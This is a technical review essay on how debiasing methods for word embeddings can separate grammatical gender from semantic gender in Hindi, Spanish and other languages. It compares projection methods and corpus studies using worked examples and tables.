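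The scores can also hide losses, because the effect size does not change when all the associations shrink together.

Part of LPSG's success follows from how the test works. For vectors of length 1, the difference that WEAT measures is

⟨x̄ − ȳ, ā − b̄⟩,

where x̄ and ȳ are the average masculine and feminine verb forms, and ā and b̄ the average male and female words. Ignoring small changes in length, projection along a unit vector u subtracts ⟨x̄ − ȳ, u⟩⟨ā − b̄, u⟩ from it. If the verb direction comes from the same verbs as the test, x̄ − ȳ points almost along it. LPSG makes u perpendicular to that direction, so it subtracts almost nothing. The verb score then stays high by construction.

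*Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings* (Bansal, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), which studies three Indian languages, avoids a similar problem by estimating its directions from ten gendered pairs per language and testing on the others. Malik and colleagues describe no such split. But one version of LPSG uses only verbs and adjectives, so entities and titles did not help define its directions. Its entity score of 1.13, against 0.99 for plain PCA, is therefore the best evidence in the appendix for the correction. It suggests that a direction learned from verbs and adjectives also protects the grammatical gender of nouns for things.

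The retention tests cannot detect the mistake of subtracting overlapping directions separately. In the earlier example, that mistake cuts the grammatical component of the verb form from 0.5 to 0.31 but raises its inner product with the pair direction from 0.25 to 0.34, because the word gains a male association. This could look like better retention in a WEAT test. With all four directions, the scores for adjectives and entities rose above those of the original vectors. The mistake could have caused this, but the projection may instead have reduced the spread within the lists. Training a classifier to predict grammatical gender from the projected vectors would be a clearer way to check for the mistake.

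### Why hard debiasing lost so much

Hard debiasing reduced the score for stereotyped adjectives the most, to 0.37, but it also removed much of the gender information. It neutralises every word missing from its list of gendered words, so forms such as *gaya* and *gayi* lose their gender component unless they are listed.

Adding verb pairs to the list changed the verb score to −1.18, meaning that masculine verb forms were now more closely associated with female words than feminine forms were. Malik and colleagues do not explain this reversal. One possible cause is that the PCA software subtracted the average of the pair differences before finding the components. Suppose pairs of people have the difference (1, 0.2) and pairs of verbs have the difference (0.2, 1), so that their inner product is positive (0.4). After the average is subtracted, the first principal component is (0.71, −0.71), on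 which the people pairs score 0.57 and the verb pairs −0.57. The equalising step makes each pair differ only along this direction, so masculine verbs end up on the same side as female words.

The scores for maths and science rose under hard debiasing, which Malik and colleagues may be wrong to interpret as a failure to debias. If every male and female word in the test belonged to an equalised pair, a neutralised word such as *ganit* (mathematics) would be equally close to both groups, and all the association scores would be zero. The remaining associations come from words that the translated lists missed, perhaps *maama* and *maami* (a mother's brother and his wife), which have no exact English equivalents. These associations could be tiny even with an effect size of 1.66, because WEAT divides by their spread. The undivided test statistic would show whether they are, but Malik and colleagues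 do not report it.

### The same correction for religion

Malik and colleagues also applied the correction to religion, where factual associations should be kept. The word *masjid* (mosque) should remain associated with Islam, but adjectives such as *hinsak* (violent) should not. They estimated one direction from Hindu and Muslim surnames and another from religious terms, then orthogonalised the first against the second.

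Here the correction did no harm but helped little. The association between surnames and positive or negative adjectives fell from 1.55 to 0.71 with or without it. The retention score for religious terms, originally 1.75, was 1.59 with the correction and 1.54 without. There is only one direction to subtract, so overlap between directions is not an issue.

### Reproduction and tests in applications

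Mukherjee and Raj (2023) independently reproduced part of the study. In *soc_bias*, they published code and results for the bias measurements in the original vectors and highlighted the scores that differ significantly from the published ones. They report in their release notes that they reproduced most of the results by following the paper's descriptions as closely as possible. They did not cover the debiasing experiments, so the LPSG scores have no independent confirmation.

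Malik and colleagues did not test LPSG in an application either. They explain that reliable Hindi datasets were scarce and that their models already performed poorly on the ones available.

Bansal and colleagues tested linear projection in Hindi applications, but without separating grammatical gender from semantic gender. They removed the span of the first four principal components of the gendered pairs from fastText vectors in English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. They then trained one program to predict occupations from short biographies and another to sort news articles by topic. They used Google Translate to translate the biographies from English. The table shows the average gap in occupation-prediction accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, and the accuracy of the news sorting.

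| Language | Gap before | Gap after | News accuracy before | News accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.47 | 7.45 | 89.14% | 89.60% |
| Hindi | 6.76 | 7.76 | 45.58% | 41.01% |
| Bengali | 7.56 | 7.52 | 84.86% | 83.70% |
| Telugu | 7.50 | 7.28 | 53.29% | 52.11% |

Of the four languages, Hindi is the only one in which the gap widened, and it also lost the most accuracy on news. It is also the only one that divides nouns for things into masculine and feminine, so this is the pattern one would expect if projection removed useful grammar. A simple measure of association had suggested the opposite, since the average imbalance between male and female words in Hindi fell from 0.015 to 0.008.

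The evidence is still thin. Bansal and colleagues report only one result per language, and the Hindi news program was weak from the start. The gap narrowed for 65% of occupations, but the average gap widened. Translation is another problem because Hindi verbs and adjectives can reveal a person's sex even after names and pronouns are removed, or make a woman appear to be a man if the translation program defaults to masculine forms.

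When Bansal and colleagues aligned the Hindi vectors with English and removed directions estimated from word pairs in both languages, the gap for Hindi biographies fell from 7.79 to 7.16. Adding the English pairs may have reduced how much grammatical gender the directions captured. But alignment with Telugu or Bengali also turned the increase into a decrease. Neither study compares corrected and uncorrected directions in an application, a test that would show whether LPSG's better retention is useful.

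### Projection in Hindi and Marathi without separating grammar

In *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, Kirtane and Anand (2022) also project along a direction that mixes grammatical and semantic gender. Marathi has a neuter gender as well as masculine and feminine. They collected 166 occupations in each language, some with one form and some with two, and checked the lists with five native speakers.

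Their main measure is the Embedding Coherence Test. It ranks occupations once by their similarity to the average male word and once by their similarity to the average female word, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the rankings agree. For occupations with two forms, the masculine forms go into the first ranking and the feminine forms into the second.

Full projection is ordinary linear projection. Partial projection then adds μ, the average of all the words in the gendered pairs, to every projected vector:

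w′ = w − ⟨w, v⟩v + μ.

| Occupations | Original | Full projection | Partial projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, one form | 86.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| Hindi, two forms | 69% | 71.4% | 90.4% |
| Marathi, one form | 51.4% | 60.6% | 99.7% |
| Marathi, two forms | 42.5% | 21.5% | 64.2% |

Full projection halved the score for Marathi occupations with two forms. Kirtane and Anand suspect that it removed gender from words that need it, such as those for *king* and *boy*. Losing grammatical gender could also have lowered the score, and the two possible causes cannot be separated in their experiment.

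They recommend partial projection because it keeps a gender component. But it adds the same μ to every word, so it cannot restore a difference between two words:

(w + μ) − (z + μ) = w − z.

Partial projection does not restore any part of the difference between *raja* (king) and *rani* (queen) that full projection erases. A simpler explanation for the high scores is that adding μ makes the average male and average female words more alike, because μ is roughly what they have in common. The two rankings then agree more closely even if the words themselves are no less stereotyped.

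Kirtane and Anand also tried a direction from PCA over the raw differences between female and male words, a method that fails if the software first subtracts the average difference. Full projection along this direction lowered coherence from 86.0% to 81.4% for one-form Hindi occupations and from 57.2% to 38.1% for words about anger. These drops look like the result of that subtraction, but this is uncertain because a second measure, based on distances instead of rankings, improved more with this direction than with the other.

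In a student project, Suvarna and Bansal separated grammatical from semantic gender in Hindi using a single grammatical direction. After the correction, most nouns for things, including those for *water* and *bowl*, lay near zero on the semantic axis, as in Spanish. But some feminine words for people fell on the masculine side, which suggests that the Hindi direction is less reliable.

The plots are also inconsistent about the imbalance that shifting is meant to correct. In a plot of definitional pairs, the feminine Hindi words lie closer to zero than the masculine ones, the reverse of Spanish. In a second plot of different words, Suvarna and Bansal report that the feminine words lie farther from zero in both languages. They give no scores, and they tried debiasing only on inanimate nouns, so it is unclear whether Hindi pairs are imbalanced in the same direction as Spanish ones.

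### Grammatical gender in newer Hindi studies

Later work on Hindi is not limited to static vectors. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Husain and colleagues, 2024) combines computational models with field studies and describes the limitations of current methods for Hindi. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) measures stereotypes in 23,400 short texts that six language models wrote in the role of Indian workers with different personalities.

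Kumar and colleagues placed about 200 stereotypically male and 200 stereotypically female words in simple sentences and averaged the sentence vectors for each group. They checked the words against lists from Malik and colleagues and from Kirtane and Anand. A sentence's score is its cosine similarity to the male average minus its similarity to the female average. The method has no step to separate out grammatical gender. If the Hindi words in the two groups differ in grammatical gender, or if the verb forms in a story affect its sentence vectors, some of the score could reflect grammar rather than stereotype.

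This matters less when comparing two personalities for workers of the same sex, since both texts should use similar verb forms. Three annotators judged such comparisons, and in 72% of the Hindi pairs, most found the text with a personality more stereotyped than the one without. Comparing male with female workers is riskier because the grammar changes together with the role.

Some experiments can control for grammatical gender without estimating a direction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to users' factual errors, wrote each gendered Hindi and German prompt in a masculine and a feminine version and averaged the results. The two versions gave very similar results, although the study measured praise and refutation, not stereotypes. Averaging works when researchers write the sentences themselves, but it doesn't help with a noun like *kitaab* (book), which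 has only one gender.

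## When right angles do not separate grammar from meaning

The correction treats the part of the pair direction at right angles to the grammatical-gender direction, d_g, as semantic gender. Subtraction guarantees the right angle, but not that this part is purely semantic. If d_g contains some semantic gender, the subtraction removes meaning along with grammar, and if d_g misses part of the grammar, some grammar remains. Even a perfect d_g would not show how much of its overlap with the pair direction is grammatical, because *man* and *woman* differ in both sex and grammatical gender.

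### Semantic gender in the grammatical direction

Zhou and colleagues learn d_g from about 6,000 common nouns, including *woman*. Nouns for women are nearly always feminine and nouns for men nearly always masculine, so each such noun adds some semantic gender to the difference between the feminine and masculine lists.

A few nouns that name people, among thousands of other nouns, barely change a grammatical gender direction computed from simple averages. Suppose that masculine nouns have an average grammatical component of 1 and feminine nouns one of −1. Suppose also that one noun in ten names a person and has a matching semantic component of 1 or −1, while the rest have a semantic component of 0. With the semantic component written first, the two averages are (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), and their difference points about 6 degrees away from the grammatical axis.

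LDA can enlarge this error, because it gives more weight to coordinates in which the nouns within each list vary little. If the variance within the lists is 0.1 in the semantic coordinate and 0.25 in the grammatical one, LDA returns a direction proportional to (0.2 ÷ 0.1, 2 ÷ 0.25) = (2, 8), which is 14 degrees away from pure grammar. Orthogonalising a pair direction of (0.8, 0.6) against it and rescaling gives (0.97, −0.24). On this axis *ghar* (house, masculine), at (0, 0.75), scores −0.18 and looks slightly female. The Hindi titles that Malik and colleagues included among their grammatical directions cause the same problem more strongly. The later projection leaves components along d_g unchanged, so any stereotype that lies along d_g also survives.

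One way to address this is to estimate d_g from inanimate nouns only, as Xiao and Li did for Spanish and French. They removed proper names and nouns for people, occupations, relatives and animals, which left almost 6,000 nouns per language. The filter is easy to apply, and any future use of the method should include it. But it solves the problem only if the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is unrelated to what people associate with men and women, and researchers disagree about that.

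### Grammar that survives the subtraction

Even with a clean list of nouns, LDA can leave grammar in the semantic-gender direction. Let Δ be the average vector of the masculine inanimate nouns minus that of the feminine ones, and let S be the covariance matrix within the two groups. A semantic direction free of grammar should give both groups the same average score, so ⟨Δ, d_s⟩ should be zero. The gap that actually remains is

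⟨Δ, d_s⟩ = ⟨Δ, d_PCA⟩ − ⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩⟨Δ, d_g⟩.

If d_g is Δ scaled to length 1, the last term equals ⟨Δ, d_PCA⟩ and the gap is zero. But LDA returns S⁻¹Δ, and the last term becomes

⟨d_PCA, S⁻¹Δ⟩⟨Δ, S⁻¹Δ⟩ ÷ ‖S⁻¹Δ‖².

This cancels the first term for every possible pair direction only if S⁻¹Δ is parallel to Δ, for example when the nouns vary equally in all directions.

The earlier LDA example shows how large the gap can be. The averages there differ by Δ = (1, 1), the variances are 1 and 4, and LDA returns (1, 0.25). Along a pair direction of (0.6, 0.8), the gap between masculine and feminine nouns is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

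| | d_g from LDA | d_g from the difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Direction before scaling | (1, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| d_s | (−0.153, 0.612) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Remaining gap along d_s | 0.459 | 0 |
| Share of the original gap | 33% | 0% |
| Share after rescaling d_s to length 1 | 52% | 0% |

With LDA, a third of the grammatical gap remains on the semantic axis, which should contain none of it, and rescaling raises the share to about half. A bias measure would then count grammatical gender as stereotype. The gap may be smaller in real Spanish vectors, since most of the inanimate nouns that Zhou and colleagues plotted lay near zero on the semantic axis, but they show only selected nouns and give no averages.

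*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from vectors, proves the general rule behind this result: no linear predictor of a class can do better than one that ignores the vectors if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, for any convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. The rule also applies to a single number such as ⟨w, d_s⟩, so d_s must be perpendicular to Δ for that number to be useless to a linear predictor.

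Directions from classifiers generally fail this condition. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains that a support vector machine's direction depends only on the words near the boundary between the classes. LDA fails because it gives little weight to coordinates with a large variance, even when the averages differ there. In English GloVe vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues hid gender from linear classifiers with one projection along the difference of averages, whereas the repeated removal of classifier directions proposed in *Null It Out* (2020) needed 10 to 15. In Xiao and Li's contextual models, removing the difference of averages closed 93% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns, compared with 44% for LDA.

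Making the group averages equal does not remove all gender information. After the single projection, a non-linear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a score with equal averages can still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance. A few outlying words can also pull an average away from most of the group. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a kind of median that resists outliers, but computing it takes too long with hundreds of coordinates.

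LDA has an advantage when a program later changes the vectors. Projecting along u, the rescaled d_s, leaves every word's score on d_g unchanged. With LDA, this score best separates masculine from feminine nouns, so the separation ratio (the squared gap divided by the variance) stays at its maximum of 1.25. With the difference of averages, u is (−0.71, 0.71), and the projected nouns vary only along (1, 1), where the ratio is 0.8. The gap between the averages is unchanged, but the ratio falls by over a third. The loss could be smaller with 300 coordinates, which leave a classifier more directions to use.

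So the difference of averages is the safer choice for measuring bias, while LDA better protects grammatical information during projection. Rescaling the vectors first, so that the nouns vary equally in all directions, removes the conflict. In the example, this means dividing the second coordinate by 2. Both methods then return (1, 0.5). Orthogonalising and projecting in the new coordinates and then undoing the rescaling gives

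w′ = w − ((w₂ − w₁) ÷ 5)(−1, 4).

The formula scores each word along (−1, 1) but subtracts along (−1, 4). Masculine and feminine nouns have equal average scores along (−1, 1), so the subtraction preserves the gap between their averages. It also preserves the best separation between them, because (−1, 4) is perpendicular to LDA's direction.

A projection that measures along one direction and subtracts along another is oblique. *LEACE* proves that an oblique projection calculated after a similar rescaling erases a concept with the smallest possible change to the vectors. In an experiment on the language model LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with the oblique method, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal one.

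### Removing one concept while keeping another

The problems so far come from how d_g is estimated, but a deeper one arises if the directions for semantic and grammatical gender are not themselves at right angles. More generally, Avitan (2026) notes in *MANCE* that vectors encode many concepts that correlate with the one being removed, and that removing it can damage them.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that when two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity ρ, removing one by orthogonal projection leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. Suppose grammatical gender is q = (0, 1) and semantic gender is p = (0.8, 0.6), so ρ = 0.6. Removing p would leave grammatical gender with 64% of its squared length. Orthogonalising p against q first and removing the result, (1, 0), leaves grammatical gender intact. But a stereotype of 0.5p = (0.4, 0.3) then becomes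 (0, 0.3), which retains 36% of the stereotype's squared length and points in the same direction as grammatical gender.

An oblique projection can remove all of p and keep all of q. Here it is

w′ = w − w₁(1, 0.75),

which turns the stereotype into (0, 0) and leaves a purely grammatical vector such as (0, 0.75) alone. The price is that it stretches some other vectors. Samanta and colleagues prove that the largest stretch is at least 1 ÷ √(1 − ρ²). This is 1.25 in the example and would be only about 1.09 if ρ were 0.389, the overlap that Zhou and colleagues measured. At ρ = 0.9 it is 2.3, and at ρ = 1 no linear method can separate the two.

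Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, turned this idea into a method called SPLICE. The user supplies labels for the concept to remove and the one to keep. SPLICE sets the covariance between the vectors and the first concept to zero, leaves the covariance with the second unchanged, and otherwise alters the vectors as little as possible. Holstege and colleagues suggest that it could be used to remove gender bias while preserving grammatical gender.

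Their closest experiment is in English. They tried to remove occupational stereotypes from Llama models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between *waiter* and *waitress*. The table shows the factor by which the odds of the next word being *he* rather than *she* are multiplied when an occupation's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

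| Model and method | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B, original | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| Llama 2 13B, SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

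Both methods removed the influence of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more factual gender in every model, but it overshot the original value in two of them. Preserving a covariance therefore does not guarantee that a model's behaviour is preserved. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort vectors, since it prioritises preserving the covariance over keeping changes to the vectors small.

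The advantage can also disappear when a linear classifier is trained on the new vectors. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if the classifier is trained without a penalty on large weights. The choice between them matters when a program uses the vectors as they are, as WEAT and analogy tests do. This result does not cover projection along u when p and q overlap, because that projection removes a different direction than SPLICE does.

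SPLICE requires data in which grammatical and semantic gender do not always match. In a list of pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer*, every male word is masculine and every female word is feminine, so the labels for sex and grammar are identical. SPLICE cannot then remove one and keep the other, because both give the same direction.

### What pairs of people cannot show

The same problem affects the correction of Zhou and colleagues. In the earlier model, the average difference within the pairs is a p + b q, where p is semantic gender and q grammatical gender. Suppose that inanimate nouns have revealed q exactly and that the pair direction has length 1. Its cosine similarity to q is then

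aρ + b,

where ρ is again the cosine similarity between p and q. This is one measurement with two unknowns. The overlap may arise because the pairs differ in grammar (b), because meaning and grammar share part of a direction (ρ), or both. All three rows of the following table fit the measured value of 0.389.

| ρ | a (meaning) | b (grammar) | Angle between d_s and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.921 | 0.389 | 0° |
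| 0.2 | 0.940 | 0.201 | 12° |
| 0.389 | 1 | 0 | 23° |

Orthogonalising gives the same d_s in every row, but d_s equals p only in the first. The earlier estimate that the grammatical part is 0.42 times the semantic part also holds only in that row. In the last row, the pair direction was already correct, and orthogonalising makes it wrong. Adding more word pairs for people cannot show which row applies.

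The last row is unlikely to be exactly right, because agreement puts grammar into the vectors of nouns for people. Some real overlap is plausible, though. Feminine forms such as *bonita* appear near both words for women and grammatically feminine nouns for things, so training could give "feminine noun" and "female person" partly the same direction.

Other kinds of words can help, because sex and grammar vary separately in them:

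| Comparison | Sex | Grammatical gender | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hombre* and *mujer* (man, woman) | differs | differs | meaning and grammar |
| *mapa* and *cuchara* (map, spoon) | none | differs | grammar, if the gender of things is arbitrary |
| *personaje* and *persona* (character, person) | either | differs | grammar in nouns for people |
| *José* and *María* | differs | differs, with fewer agreeing words nearby | mostly meaning |
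| *fuerza* and *flor* (strength, flower) | none | both feminine | stereotype |

Each comparison would need many words, so that unrelated differences in meaning average out.

Inanimate nouns give the size of the grammatical difference as well as its direction, so it can be subtracted without assuming that the semantic direction p and the grammatical direction q are at right angles. Suppose that p = (0.8, 0.6) and q = (0, 1), and that the average difference is p + 0.5q = (0.8, 1.1) for people and 0.5q = (0, 0.5) for things. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly p. Orthogonalising the difference for people against q gives (1, 0) after rescaling, which is 37 degrees away from p.

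This subtraction assumes that grammar adds the same amount to nouns for people as to nouns for things. It may not, since the two kinds of noun appear near different words. Nouns of fixed gender could test the assumption. Spanish *persona* is feminine and *personaje* masculine whether they refer to a man or a woman, so the average difference between masculine and feminine nouns of this kind should reflect grammatical gender but little of the person's sex. If it matches the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for things, the subtraction is sound, and if not, it can be subtracted instead. However, languages have few such nouns, so their individual meanings would not average out well. Zhou and colleagues also left out some of them, such as French *médecin* (doctor).

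Personal names are plentiful, and their embeddings should contain less grammatical gender relative to semantic gender than those of nouns. Spanish names normally appear without an article, which removes one source of grammatical gender, although adjectives still agree with them, as in *María está cansada* (María is tired). In Hindi, a name that is the subject of a transitive verb in the past often has no effect on the verb's form. But names also reflect the age, region, religion and fame of the people who bear them, so researchers would have to balance the lists of names for these traits.

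The last comparison in the table avoids agreement by looking for stereotypes among nouns of the same grammatical gender, using human ratings to decide which feminine nouns people associate with men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses a similar constraint, applied within each class of a task instead of across all the data. A direction estimated separately within the feminine and masculine nouns would contain little grammatical information even if p and q overlap. But it would capture stereotypes about things, which may differ from stereotypes about people.

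### Is the gender of things arbitrary?

Using inanimate nouns to find d_g relies on their gender being arbitrary. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) quotes Mark Twain's complaint that German gender is arbitrary ("a young lady has no sex, while a turnip has") and tests the claim in 18 languages, including Spanish, French and Hindi.

The test needs a measure of meaning that grammar has not influenced, so it uses vectors from five languages without grammatical gender: English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish. For each of the 90 combinations, software used three quarters of the nouns to find the direction in the genderless language's vectors that correlated best with the nouns' gender in the other language. It then measured the correlation on the remaining nouns.

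The correlation was significant in 55 of the 90 combinations. The abstract reports a significant correlation in all 18 languages, but the results show none for Croatian, Slovak or Ukrainian with any of the five sets of vectors, possibly because the noun lists were short. The gender of nouns for things is therefore not completely arbitrary in most of these languages. But meaning can predict gender without any link to men and women. In Spanish, for example, names for fruits are often feminine and names for the trees that bear them masculine, as in *manzana* (apple) and *manzano* (apple tree). The paper questions whether any one category explains the pattern across languages.

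Kann's network, by contrast, could not predict gender from vectors trained on lemmatised text. The two findings are compatible if the link is weak, since a correlation can be statistically significant without being strong enough to predict gender better than always guessing the more common one.

A separate question is whether people write about a thing differently depending on the gender of its noun. *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (Williams, Cotterell and colleagues, 2020) examined this using Wikipedia in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The researchers reduced adjectives and verbs to their dictionary forms, so that grammatical agreement could not produce a link, and measured how well a noun's gender predicts the words used with it. They then compared the result with those from 10,000 random reassignments of gender.

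Gender was significantly linked in all six languages to adjectives and to verbs that take the noun as subject or direct object. As a check, Williams and colleagues tested the nouns' case and number, which should be unrelated to gender, and found no link. The links were stronger for nouns naming people and animals than for nouns naming things. The researchers did not examine whether the adjectives were stereotypical or control for meaning. If names for fruits are mostly feminine, feminine nouns will often appear with *ripe*, whatever speakers think about gender.

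Stanczak and colleagues added this control for German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They used a causal model in which a noun's meaning can affect both its gender and its adjectives, and estimated how the adjectives would change if the gender were different but the meaning the same. Without the control, gender and adjectives shared between 0.24 and 0.55 bits of information. With it, they shared less than 0.001 bits in every language, under both measures of meaning tested.

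Stanczak and colleagues call the remaining effect insignificant in their abstract. Their permutation test did find a significant difference from a model trained on random genders, but they describe the effect as minuscule. The way they fitted the model may partly explain the size of the drop. They point out that a poor measure of meaning should leave more of the original link in place. Yet the Polish vectors derived from WordNet, a database of word relations, hardly matched human judgements of similarity (a correlation of 0.09) and left the smallest effect of all, under a millionth of a bit. The Spanish word2vec vectors matched human judgements better (a correlation of 0.42) and still left only 0.00005 bits, so the main conclusion does not depend on the Polish result.

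The psychological evidence that grammatical gender affects how speakers think about objects is weaker still. In 2014, Mickan and others reported two failed attempts to replicate the experiment on how German and Spanish speakers describe the same objects. Williams and colleagues cite other experiments, which found that readers' brains respond to gender mismatches and that a gendered article can help people recognise the noun that follows. These experiments show that speakers use grammatical gender when they process language, but not that they think of things with feminine nouns as female.

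Xiao and Li disagree, arguing that Spanish literature and culture link *luna* (moon, feminine) with softness and emotion and *sol* (sun, masculine) with strength. They also cite a study in which classifiers predicted the gender of nouns from the adjectives language models used to describe them. Individual nouns may well have such associations. But the objection to the raw link in Wikipedia also applies to the classifier result, because the adjectives used to describe a noun depend on its meaning, and meaning is related to gender.

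### What each answer means for the correction

If the grammatical gender of nouns for things were arbitrary, differences in meaning between masculine and feminine nouns would cancel out over thousands of them. The average difference between the two groups would then reflect only grammar, and the reply to over-subtraction would succeed.

If grammatical gender correlates with topics such as fruits and trees, d_g also captures some of that topic information. This does limited harm, because *man* and *woman* hardly differ in their relation to fruit, so subtracting d_g removes little topic information from the pair direction. But the 92% accuracy with which Zhou and colleagues predicted the gender of Spanish nouns may be partly due to topic.

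The correction does harm when feminine nouns more often name things that people associate with women, or when writers describe the things those nouns name in feminine terms. Then d_g contains semantic gender even without any nouns for people, and the correction leaves part of the stereotype in place. The plot by Zhou and colleagues cannot rule this out, because orthogonalising pulls the averages of masculine and feminine nouns together on the semantic axis whether the original gap came from grammar or from stereotype.

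The corpus studies best support the second answer. Gender is related to meaning, but it seems to have almost no effect itself on which adjectives writers choose. One possible cause of the harmful case is therefore unlikely, but the other is still possible because none of these studies measured whether feminine nouns tend to name things associated with women.

English vectors could provide that measurement. Researchers could translate the masculine and feminine nouns into English and compare the two lists' average scores on the English gender direction, which grammatical agreement does not affect. If the averages differ, researchers could drop or reweight nouns until they match, and then estimate d_g. McCurdy and Serbetçi used a small-scale version of this control when they chose objects whose grammatical gender is opposite in German and Spanish.

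## Removing grammatical gender from the vectors or from the training text

Zhou and colleagues estimate a grammatical-gender direction so that debiasing can preserve it. The opposite strategy is to remove grammatical gender, so that any remaining association with men or women should come from meaning. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan remove it from trained vectors, while Gonen and colleagues keep it out by changing the training text.

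### Repeated projection

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan wanted to explain why Polish vectors had associated science with women and the humanities with men, the reverse of what psychologists find in people. Grammatical gender was an obvious possible explanation, because the science words on the Polish test list were feminine nouns.

They used fastText vectors for French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. For each language, they took 6,000 masculine and feminine nouns from grammatically annotated texts and tried to exclude nouns for people and animals. They then repeated three steps:

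1. Train a linear support vector machine to tell masculine from feminine nouns.
2. Take the classifier's direction d_g, scaled to length 1, and project it out of the word vectors: w′ = w − ⟨w, d_g⟩d_g.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and go back to step 2, until accuracy falls to the 50% expected from guessing.

The first classifier correctly classified over 96% of nouns. Accuracy averaged 75% after one round and approached 50% within 15 rounds. LDA gave very similar results, but the support vector machine was faster.

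*Null It Out*, which introduced the general method, explains that one round is not enough because several directions can each carry part of the same distinction. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so 15 rounds remove 15 of the 300 dimensions.

To check the result, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used a version of WEAT that compares masculine and feminine nouns for things. They chose pairs that are close in meaning but opposite in grammatical gender, such as Italian *atomo* (atom, masculine) and *molecola* (molecule, feminine). They avoided nouns whose stereotypes match their grammatical gender, such as Spanish *moda* (fashion, feminine) and *baloncesto* (basketball, masculine). The table shows how strongly the nouns were associated with words such as *father* and *mother*.

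| Language | Effect size before | Effect size after | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| German | 1.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Italian | 1.79 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 1.85 | 1.34 | 0.001 |
| Spanish | 1.83 | 1.23 | 0.001 |

After a single round, the effect size was still above 1.0 in every language. This matters for the method of Zhou and colleagues too, because for measurement their correction is equivalent to one round of deletion. If p is the pair direction and d_s the semantic-gender direction, then

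⟨w′, p⟩ = ⟨w, p⟩ − ⟨w, d_g⟩⟨p, d_g⟩ = ⟨w, d_s⟩.

Removing the grammatical component from a noun's vector gives the noun the same score as removing it from the gender direction. The semantic-gender direction therefore probably still contains some grammatical information, and subtracting more grammatical directions from it should make it a better measure.

Deleting grammatical gender reduced the association of the Spanish noun *fuerza* (strength) with female words from an effect size of 1.0 to −0.01, where a negative value means a male association. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan conclude that the noun's grammatical gender was not masking a masculine stereotype. But deletion was incomplete in Spanish, and feminine nouns still leaned towards female words on average. A feminine noun with a score of zero may therefore have a more male association than is typical for feminine nouns, so comparing *fuerza*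 with other feminine nouns would be a fairer test than comparing it with zero.

### Why Spanish and Polish resist

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suggest that grammatical gender is harder to remove from Polish because its gender system is more complex. Polish has masculine, feminine and neuter in the singular and two other classes in the plural, while their classifier distinguishes only masculine from feminine. This cannot be the whole explanation, since German also has a neuter and Spanish has only two classes.

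Noun endings do not seem to be the main cause either. When Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan repeated the test with word2vec vectors, which do not depend on spelling, grammatical gender was still hard to remove from Spanish and Polish. The comparison is rough, because those vectors had 100 dimensions and were trained on different texts.

Stopping once the classifier falls to 50% accuracy may be part of the problem. The WEAT score depends on the difference between the average masculine and average feminine noun vectors, which can still be nonzero at that point. Projecting out this difference would remove it for the nouns on the training list, but not necessarily for the test nouns.

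It is also possible that little grammatical gender remains in the Spanish and Polish vectors. An effect size stays the same when all associations shrink in proportion, so 1.23 could reflect a tiny but consistent difference. The test statistic, which is not divided by the standard deviation, would settle this, but Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan report only effect sizes.

### Comparison with human associations

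If grammatical gender distorts bias scores, removing it should bring the scores closer to human associations. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan compared their scores with results from the Implicit Association Test, the timed psychological test on which WEAT is based. One comparison pairs science and humanities with male and female words, and the other pairs career and family with male and female first names. A positive score indicates an association in the stereotypical direction.

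| Language | Science, before | Science, after | Science, people | Career, before | Career, after | Career, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.31 | 1.52 | 0.35 |

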